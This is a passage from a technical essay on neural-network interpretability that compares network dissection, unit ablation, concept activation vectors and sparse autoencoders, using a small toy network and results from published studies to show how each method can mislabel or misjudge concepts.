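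The labels also depend on the list of concepts. If text were not on the list, the best matches for h3 would be fur and grass, both at 0.25 and far above the cut-off. Network dissection would then name the unit after fur or grass, even though the unit lowers the animal score. Bau and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, in which a unit scores poorly because its concept is missing from Broden. A wrong name may be worse for an auditor than no name, especially since shortcuts such as watermarks are unlikely to be on a general-purpose list.

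### Rotating the axes

A layer's units are the axes of its activation space, but other axes could describe the same space. Earlier research had suggested that random combinations of units were as interpretable as individual units. If so, labelling units rather than random combinations would be somewhat arbitrary.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a network trained to recognise scenes, so that each new axis was a mixture of the original channels. When they repeated the dissection, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. It fell by less when the rotation was smaller.

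The rotation removes no information. If Q is the rotation, r the rotated activations and g the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) is exactly the original output, because Qᵀ undoes the rotation. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn from rotated activations by retraining the layers above a frozen layer. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

The toy network shows how this can happen. Rotating the first two axes by 45° replaces h1 and h2 with

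u = (h1 + h2)/√2 and v = (h1 − h2)/√2,

and the score becomes 2·ReLU((u + v)/√2 − h3), which is the same as before for every image. But u is now about 2.1 both for fur alone (image B) and for grass alone (image C), so neither name fits it well. The output also depends on u, even though it still doesn't depend on grass.

The experiment is good evidence that training tends to align concepts with individual units more than chance would, and equally good evidence that a network can work without this alignment. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. A low detector count therefore doesn't mean that a layer encodes few concepts, since the concepts may lie along directions that combine several units.

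### Matching combinations of channels

Net2Vec looks for such directions. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi learned a weight w_k for every channel in a layer and predicted the concept's region with

M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k]).

A_k(x) is channel k's activation map for image x, and the bracket equals 1 where the channel exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and pixels above 0.5 count as the concept. Network dissection corresponds to the special case in which one channel has weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

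The researchers compared the learned combinations with the best single channel on 682 Broden concepts, using held-out images. The combination did at least as well for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the last. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training examples or objects that covered less than 1% of the image. Performance at outlining concepts peaked with 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

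This is consistent with the rotation experiment. Random combinations of channels match concepts worse than single channels do, but combinations fitted to a concept usually match it better. That is partly expected, because a fitted combination can consist of a single channel if the others don't help. It is more informative that single channels often missed the concept altogether. Even the best channel for "dog" had no overlap with the dog in many images, usually because its activation never reached the threshold. The dataset-wide IoU hides these failures, as do displays of a channel's strongest examples.

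A single channel could also encode several concepts. One AlexNet channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person might reasonably group as one concept. Other channels are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated concepts, and researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to separate these meanings. Net2Vec is a kind of probe, so it measures whether a network encodes a concept, not whether the network uses it.

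### Removing units from a classifier and a generator

In 2020, Bau and colleagues added the missing test by setting channels in the scene classifier's last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining, and measuring how well the network could still distinguish each class from all the others. For each class, they ranked the channels by how much removing each one reduced performance on training images, then removed groups of them and tested the network on new images.

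For the class "ski resort", the four most important channels had the labels "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree".

| Channels removed (of 512) | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

Twenty channels were nearly enough to recognise ski resorts, and without them the network did little better than guessing. Across classes, removing the 20 most important channels for each class reduced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by an average of 3.6%.

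These ablation effects are large, but the channels were chosen by ablation, and the labels were only used to name them afterwards. The names make sense for ski resorts, and channels important to many classes tended to have a higher IoU than channels important to one class or none. But a "snow" channel may also respond to other white surfaces, so the claim that the network uses snow depends on how accurate the label is.

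The second experiment did use labels to choose the units. It involved a generative adversarial network (a model that learns to produce realistic images) trained on photographs of churches. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 channels that best matched "tree", the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 generated images. The buildings stayed, and the model filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. Forcing 20 "door" channels to a high activation added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, so the effect depended on what else the network was generating at that position.

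A channel's label may predict how the network uses it better in a generator than in a classifier, because the labelled regions are part of the generator's output. A high IoU for "tree" links a generator channel's activity to trees in the generated image, whereas in a classifier it links the activity only to trees in the input. However, nearly half of the tree area remained, which suggests that other channels also contributed to the trees.

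### Do selective units matter?

Two years earlier, researchers had disagreed about whether units with a clear meaning were important at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit preferred one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_−max is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers removed units one at a time to test whether removing more selective units did more damage to the network's overall performance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing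 more selective channels tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might mislead researchers about how networks work. They noted, however, that they had measured selectivity for classes rather than features. Network dissection mostly labels features, such as fur or snow.

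Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. Removing a "bed" channel from AlexNet reduced its accuracy over 365 scene classes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

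Any removal will look harmful if it is judged by the worst-affected of 365 classes, because some class always does badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the rotated layer. This hurt the worst-affected classes less than removing single channels did, so the specialisation seems to be real.

The study also tested whether a channel's labels predict how the network uses it. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from a channel's IoU scores for all the concepts, which class would be harmed most by removing that channel. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38.67% of channels, far better than guessing among 365 classes. A channel's concepts therefore partly predict where the network uses it.

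Both sides relied mainly on removing units one at a time, which can miss the importance of units that do the same job. If a network uses the larger activation of two identical fur units, removing either one has no effect, but removing both removes the fur signal. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that such redundancy may explain some of the conflicting results. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found features represented redundantly in several units. It also found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few and some not at all.

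Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units to learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalising selectivity during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important early in learning, so some selective units may be left over from a period when the network depended on them more.

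### Labelling units without outlines

Detailed outlines take a lot of work to draw. Using a segmentation model saves human effort but adds errors, and the one Bau and colleagues used had an average IoU of 23.4% on objects. IoU is calculated by comparing the outlines with an enlarged activation map, so a difference between two networks can partly reflect the size of their grids. Fong and Vedaldi found that the last layer they tested in GoogLeNet, with a 7 × 7 grid, outlined concepts less well than VGG-16's 14 × 14 grid, but an earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 × 14 grid did better than VGG-16.

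*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units without outlined image regions, using CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP scores every image against every word in a vocabulary, and the method gives each unit the word whose scores best match the unit's activations across the images. The vocabulary can be any set of words, but someone has to supply it. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applied the method to vision transformers and added a cut-off for how close the match must be, because not every neuron has a clear label.

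*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extend the predefined list of concepts. The language model proposes a concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model uses the scores to make its next proposal, and this repeats for ten rounds. For one unit, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the concepts *LINE* found were missing from the predefined lists.

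Whether these labels are better depends on the measure. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best alternative. The AUC is the probability that a picture of the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image without it. The label "poodle" would score close to 1 for a unit that responds to all dogs, because poodles activate the unit more than almost any random image does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that AUC fails basic sanity checks, as do judgements based only on the examples that activate a unit most strongly.

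Correlation between the label and the unit's activation over all images passes those checks, but the methods look worse by this measure. LINE's correlation on the same network was about 0.08, and on a ResNet-50 trained on scenes it scored 0.036, below the 0.057 of an older method called Describe-and-Dissect. These figures used another model to rate how well each image fitted the label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used human raters to estimate the correlation, in a comparison that predates LINE. The best method overall was Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It beat newer methods based on language models, perhaps because many units don't have a single meaning.

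Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited the labelled concept out of images and measured how far the unit's activation fell. This tests whether the label fits the unit, not whether the unit affects the output, so even the toy network's unused grass unit would pass.

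## What do concept activation vectors measure?

Network dissection labels one unit at a time, using a fixed list of concepts. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction that may combine any number of units, for a concept the user defines by collecting examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a way of scoring them called testing with CAVs (TCAV). Training a linear probe on the examples tests whether a layer encodes the concept. The derivative of a class score along the probe's direction then measures how sensitive the score is to that direction, which is one sense in which a network can use a concept.

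### From example images to a TCAV score

Suppose someone wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both through the network and record the activations at some layer l. They then train a linear classifier to find a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The CAV for a concept C, written v_C, is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to this boundary and pointing towards the concept's examples.

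For an image x and a class k, the sensitivity is

S_C,k(x) = lim_(ε→0) [h_k(f_l(x) + ε·v_C) − h_k(f_l(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(f_l(x)) · v_C,

where f_l(x) stands for the activations at layer l, and h_k is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for class k. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, X_k, for which this sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = |{x ∈ X_k : S_C,k(x) > 0}| / |X_k|.

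If the score for stripes and zebras is 0.8, a small step in the stripes direction raises the zebra score for 80% of the zebra pictures. The 0.8 depends only on whether the zebra score rises for each picture, not on how much.

Any two sets of images can be used to train a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new set of random counterexamples each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, since a direction unrelated to the class should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. In one layer, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but its CAV failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

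A small effect can pass this test if it is consistent across runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs passes easily (t is about 4.5), although the direction lowers the class score for almost half of the images. The runs also use the same concept examples, so a flaw in those examples affects every run.

### Grass CAVs in the toy network

The toy network shows how much a CAV depends on the examples used to compute it. The network's score is f = 2·ReLU(h1 − h3), and at image A, which shows fur on grass, the gradient is (2, 0, −2). Suppose an auditor computes a CAV for grass using images like A as examples and blank images as counterexamples. The two groups lie at (3, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so the CAV is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The derivative at A along this CAV is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, so the auditor would conclude that grass raises the animal score.

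With images like C, which show only grass, the CAV is (0, 1, 0) and the derivative is 0, which is correct. Both probes separate their examples perfectly, so you can't tell from their accuracy that one of them mixes grass with fur. The table gives the TCAV scores over the four images that contain an animal (A, B, D and E).

| Concept | Examples | Counterexamples | CAV | Derivative at A | TCAV score |
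|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | B | blank | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.75 |
| Grass | A | blank | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Grass | C | blank | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | A | B | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Text | E | A | (0, 0, 1) | −2 | 0 |

The misleading grass CAV gets the same score as the fur CAV, 0.75. Neither reaches 1, because the gradient on image E is zero. The significance test would not reveal the mistake either, because every batch of blank images gives the same direction and therefore the same score.

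Better counterexamples would reveal it. Images A and B differ only in the grass, so a probe can separate them only by the grass. Kim and colleagues move toward this with relative CAVs, which separate stripes from dots and meshes instead of from random pictures. Relative CAVs are harder to interpret in one respect, because moving along one means both more stripes and less of the other textures, and either could raise the score.

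The derivative of −2 for text describes how the model's output would change if a little text appeared on image A, so it is not a contribution. Later researchers combined TCAV with integrated gradients to calculate contributions instead.

Text and grass also both have a TCAV score of 0, although text lowers the animal score and grass has no effect on it. This is partly because the network is so small. In a trained network, a derivative is almost never exactly zero, so an irrelevant concept usually has a mix of positive and negative derivatives and a TCAV score near 0.5.

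### Can TCAV show that a concept drives a decision?

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on versions of these data with different amounts of noise in the captions. Without noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word, such as "rabbit". A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both, so the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out which it used.

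For cabs, accuracy without captions was high at every noise level, and so was the TCAV score for the cab pictures. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the cucumber pictures rose with it. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that affect a network's class score, for the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. From these maps, people correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

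This result is encouraging because TCAV measures sensitivity and removing the captions is an ablation, yet the two agreed. But the test was fairly easy, because the picture and the caption are very different concepts and the researchers could make clean examples of each by shuffling the pixels around the captions.

A medical case gives some further support. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was relatively high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

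Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that TCAV finds correlations between activations and human concepts but cannot show whether those concepts drive the model's decisions. I think this is right about TCAV's first step but wrong about its second.

The probe picks up whatever separates the two sets of images, whether or not that is the concept. But the derivative comes from the network's own computation. It measures how the score changes when the activations shift slightly and everything else stays fixed, so it reflects a very small intervention, not a correlation across images. In the toy network, the layer encodes grass perfectly, and the grass CAV from image C still correctly gets a derivative of 0.

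Stevens and colleagues' argument is stronger when small and large steps have different effects, as they do for the text on image E. They propose suppressing sparse autoencoder features and observing how the output changes, which can detect such effects.

A larger intervention doesn't correct a misnamed direction. All of image A's activation, (3, 3, 0), lies along the misleading grass CAV, so removing that direction leaves (0, 0, 0) and the score falls from 6 to 0. An auditor running this experiment would have what looks like causal evidence that the network uses grass. Researchers can ablate CAVs and sparse autoencoder features in the same way, so the more important difference between the methods is where the directions come from.

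### Filters and patterns

Even well-chosen examples can produce the wrong direction, because the direction that best separates two groups of examples is not always the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) apply this point to CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space*, drawing on a 2014 brain imaging paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. They use "filter" for a classifier's weights, "pattern" for the change the concept produces in the activations, and "distractor" for anything else that varies in them.

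Suppose the auditor of the toy network collects new photographs without fur, some with grass and some without, and that glare raises h2 and h3 by the same amount in each photograph, anywhere from 0 to 4. Grass still adds 3 to h2. The grass unit, h2, can no longer identify grass alone, because strong glare without grass gives h2 = 4 and grass without glare gives h2 = 3. The difference h2 − h3 separates the two groups perfectly, since it is 3 with grass and 0 without. A linear classifier that maximizes the gap between the groups therefore finds the direction (0, 1, −1)/√2.

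The weight on h3 is there only to cancel the glare, but it also changes the sensitivity. The derivative at image A is again 2/√2, or 1.41, and all of it comes from the text unit. Under TCAV, grass would appear to raise the animal score, but a step along this direction raises the score by reducing text.

Pahde and colleagues propose replacing the filter with the pattern. A filter predicts the concept label t from the activations a, and a pattern predicts the activations from the label:

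v_pattern = cov(a, t) / var(t).

When the label is yes or no, the pattern points from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it. If glare is equally common in both groups, it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The pattern is then (0, 1, 0) after scaling to length 1, and the derivative is 0.

To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a concept and measured the true change in activation. In every convolutional layer of VGG-16, on three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true change than the filter was, though the filter separated the images better, as expected. They also trained networks on images of artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a type of wing or beak, with all other parts random. The networks had to use the defining part, so its TCAV score should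 be far from 0.5. Patterns gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks, while filters did so only for ResNet-18.

The choice between a pattern and a filter also matters for correcting a model. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset so that networks would learn the timestamp as a shortcut. They then fine-tuned the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp CAV. In VGG-16, the share of LRP relevance on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with a pattern, but only to 54–60% with the filters. In ResNet-18, the share fell only from 30% to 28% with a pattern, while accuracy rose from 54% to 73% on images with timestamps and fell from 84% to 76% on clean images.

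Averaging removes a distractor only if it is equally common in both groups. When image A is compared with blanks, the difference between the averages is (3, 3, 0), so the pattern gives the same misleading grass CAV as the filter.

### Concepts that occur together

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of mixing, which they call entanglement, using artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. In one version of the data, all colours, shapes and textures occurred independently. In another, only triangles could be red, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more similar. When red and triangles occurred only together, the two CAVs were almost the same.

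The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles. In the network trained on independent concepts, only those two had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the network trained on the second version, "red" also had a high score. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles and so probably did not use colour. That is fairly convincing evidence that the network did not need red, but weaker evidence that red had no effect on the class score. Red was a reliable sign of a triangle in the training data, so it could have raised a class score that was already high enough for a correct classification.

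Concepts that exclude each other can also become entangled. The CAVs for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, so moving towards red also meant moving away from blue and green.

A CAV can also depend on position, because the probe can give each cell of a channel's grid its own weight. When Nicolson and colleagues trained a CAV on stripes that appeared only on the left, most of its weight fell on the left of the activation grid. An auditor who didn't notice this would label the CAV "stripes" when it represents "stripes on the left". Researchers can also use this effect deliberately to test whether a network treats a concept differently in different places. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while the scores of CAVs for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs.

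### Different answers from different layers

The user also has to choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the result. Nicolson and colleagues found that probes could identify shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer of a network trained on the artificial images. But for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for crosses suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, probe accuracy for stripes was above 96% in every layer they tested. Results from one late layer indicated that stripes raised the scores for tigers and leopards, while results from earlier layers indicated no sensitivity to stripes.

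They also prove that two CAVs in different layers can have exactly the same effect on every input only if the part of the network between the layers is a linear function plus, at most, a function whose output repeats each time the first CAV is added to its input. A trained network is very unlikely to meet this condition, so CAVs with the same label in two layers will generally represent somewhat different versions of the concept.

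To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|,

where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above that of random CAVs. The result is 1 if all layers agree about the direction of the effect, 0.5 if a quarter of them disagree and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, so layers usually agreed. But consistency was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the combinations of class and concept in the artificial data and for 14% in ImageNet.

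Several of these problems appeared when Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and made CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. The probes were only 50% to 65% accurate with random images as counterexamples. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. But CAVs with opposite meanings, such as those for regular and irregular vascular structures, were then often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because they had the same counterexamples.

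The TCAV scores looked reasonable despite this. Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores were consistent across layers. But Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores. The probes were much more accurate for rulers, which appear in some clinical photographs and could serve as a shortcut. However, the TCAV score from one layer suggested that a ruler raised the melanoma score, and the TCAV score from another layer suggested the opposite.

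### Does an accurate probe find the right concept?

Low accuracy was a useful warning in the melanoma case, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a probe has learned its concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet-50. For each object, such as a horse, they collected horse-free images that the probe had wrongly labelled as containing a horse, then trained a second probe to separate these from other horse-free images. Although the second probes were trained without any images of their objects, they identified those objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

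The two probes for each object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the overlap may be harmless, since a cow mistaken for a horse shares real features with horses. But images optimised to match the "car" CAV showed roads and vegetation, which are not parts of a car.

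Probes can easily make such mistakes because a layer has far more activations than the user has examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 50 images with each object and 50 without it, and a linear boundary could perfectly separate the training images for all 148 objects. Many directions can separate the images, and training doesn't guarantee that the probe finds the one that represents only the object.

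A more demanding test is to put the objects on random backgrounds:

| Type of CAV | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Pattern | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Trained on object outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Part of the drop may be because the edited images look strange, but the CAVs trained on outlines lost much less, so the ordinary probes probably relied heavily on backgrounds. Patterns did no better, which fits the toy example, because grass is more common in pictures with horses than in pictures without them, so it doesn't cancel out in the averages.

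These CAVs were imperfect but still contained information about their objects. For the concept "dog", a small step along the CAV raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. In several late layers, however, the scores of dog breeds did not clearly rise. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to CAVs that fitted the concept poorly, and advise against choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone.

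### Evidence from language models

Researchers who study language models met the same problem earlier, because they often use probes without then measuring sensitivity. A probe might predict a word's part of speech from a model's activations because the activations encode grammar, or because the probe has learned which words are usually nouns. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorising words.

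They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (This is unrelated to the class selectivity of units.) They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

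The three probes are almost equally good at grammar, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make each word's identity easier to read.

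Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but criticised this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, so the task tests memory and does not resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its new probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another of the paper's tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers gives some reason for doubt, since activations that make words easier to identify also make random labels easier to learn.

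Later work has adapted the controls to the question being studied. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run, called patching, would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

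These controls all concern what a network encodes, and even a perfectly selective probe can find information that the network doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this by training some models on tasks that required a particular grammatical property, such as a verb's tense or whether its subject was singular or plural, and others on tasks that didn't. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. This held when the researchers trained the word representations from scratch, so the unneeded information was not simply left over from earlier training on other text.

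*Amnesic Probing* (2020) instead removes a property from a model's representation and measures how its predictions change, which is an ablation effect. The researchers applied this to word prediction in BERT, an early transformer, and found that a property could be easy to read from the activations without being important for the predictions. The same procedure would give the right answer for grass in the toy network, as long as it removed the direction (0, 1, 0) and not the misleading grass CAV.

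## What do sparse autoencoder features represent, and does the network rely on them?

A user has to choose a concept before computing its concept activation vector, so the method is little help to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from a layer's activations alone, and a person or a language model names them afterwards. The resulting dictionary describes what the layer encodes. Editing a single feature has changed a network's predictions in some experiments, but removing one made almost no difference in others.

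### More concepts than units

SAEs are meant to deal with polysemantic units, such as the VGG-16 channel that responded to both cars and coarse patterns. A common explanation for such units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction instead of a unit. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

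x = Σ_j a_j·f_j,

where x is the list of activations in a layer, f_j is the direction of feature j and a_j is its strength. There are many more features than units, but on any one input most of the strengths are zero.

Two units can represent three features, for example with the directions (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120° apart. We read a feature by multiplying the activations by its direction, entry by entry, adding up the products and applying ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the sums are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present, each gets a reading of only 1/2. If all three are present, they cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only if few features occur at the same time. It also produces polysemantic units, since the first unit here changes with all three features and the second with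 two.

Polysemantic units alone don't prove that a layer uses superposition. Heap, Lawson and colleagues note in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that units can be polysemantic even in a network with random weights.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, trained on the activations of another network. Its encoder computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary, and its decoder uses these to rebuild the original activations:

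z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

Each feature j has its own column of W_dec, called its decoder direction, d_j. If feature 7 has an activation of 2, the decoder adds 2·d_7 to the reconstruction. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has units. For a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features, 32 for every unit.

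With so many features, an SAE could rebuild the activations perfectly without finding anything meaningful. The standard loss therefore has two terms, averaged over many inputs:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ_j |z_j|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The length of each decoder direction is usually fixed at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

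The penalty also makes reconstructions too small. If a feature needs an activation of 4 to rebuild an input exactly, the loss at activation z is (4 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 4 − λ/2. Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest activations on each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold and sets any activation below it to zero.

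### What the loss leaves out

None of these designs includes the network's output in the loss. An SAE learns features that help reconstruct the activations, whether or not they affect the output. In the toy network, h1 (fur) and h2 (grass) have the same variance over the six images, so reconstructing grass reduces the loss as much as reconstructing fur, although grass never affects the score.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its training images. If it is trained only on blank images and images like A, where the activations are (3, 3, 0), a single feature along (1, 1, 0)/√2 can reconstruct all the activations. That feature's activation on A is 3√2, or about 4.24. Separate fur and grass features would reconstruct them equally well, but their activations would add up to 6, so the penalty is lower for the merged feature. The merged feature has the same direction as the misleading grass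 CAV in the previous section.

Adding images B (fur alone) and C (grass alone) makes separate features worthwhile. The merged feature can only rebuild B as (1.5, 1.5, 0), an image with half the fur and some grass that isn't there, which leaves a squared error of 4.5. The error on C is the same. A dictionary with one feature for fur and one for grass rebuilds all three images exactly. But if the dictionary has room for a third feature, the penalty favours keeping the merged one as well:

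| Image | Two features (fur, grass) | Three features (merged, fur, grass) |
|---|---|---|
| A, fur on grass | 3, 3 | 4.24, 0, 0 |
| B, fur alone | 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| C, grass alone | 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Total activation | 12 | 10.24 |

An encoder can easily produce the pattern on the right. For fur, it computes ReLU(h1 − h2), which is 3 on image B and 0 on image A. The fur feature is then inactive on image A, which clearly contains fur. Researchers call this absorption, where a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead.

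One remedy is to include the output in the loss. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, list several research groups that have tried to make a language model predict text better when an SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. For the toy network, one could add β·(f(x) − f(x̂))², where β is a weight and f is the animal score. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one feature, and ignore the biases and the sparsity penalty. Over images A, B and C, the errors are:

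| Single feature | Squared reconstruction error | Scores after reconstruction (true scores 6, 6, 0) | Squared score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 18 | 6, 6, 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 18 | 0, 0, 0 | 72 |
| Merged | 9 | 6, 3, 3 | 18 |

The merged feature gives the best reconstruction, and the fur feature gives the best score. When β is above 0.5, the fur feature has the lowest total loss. However, the dictionary no longer describes everything the layer encodes, because an SAE trained this way is less likely to include grass.

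### Naming the features

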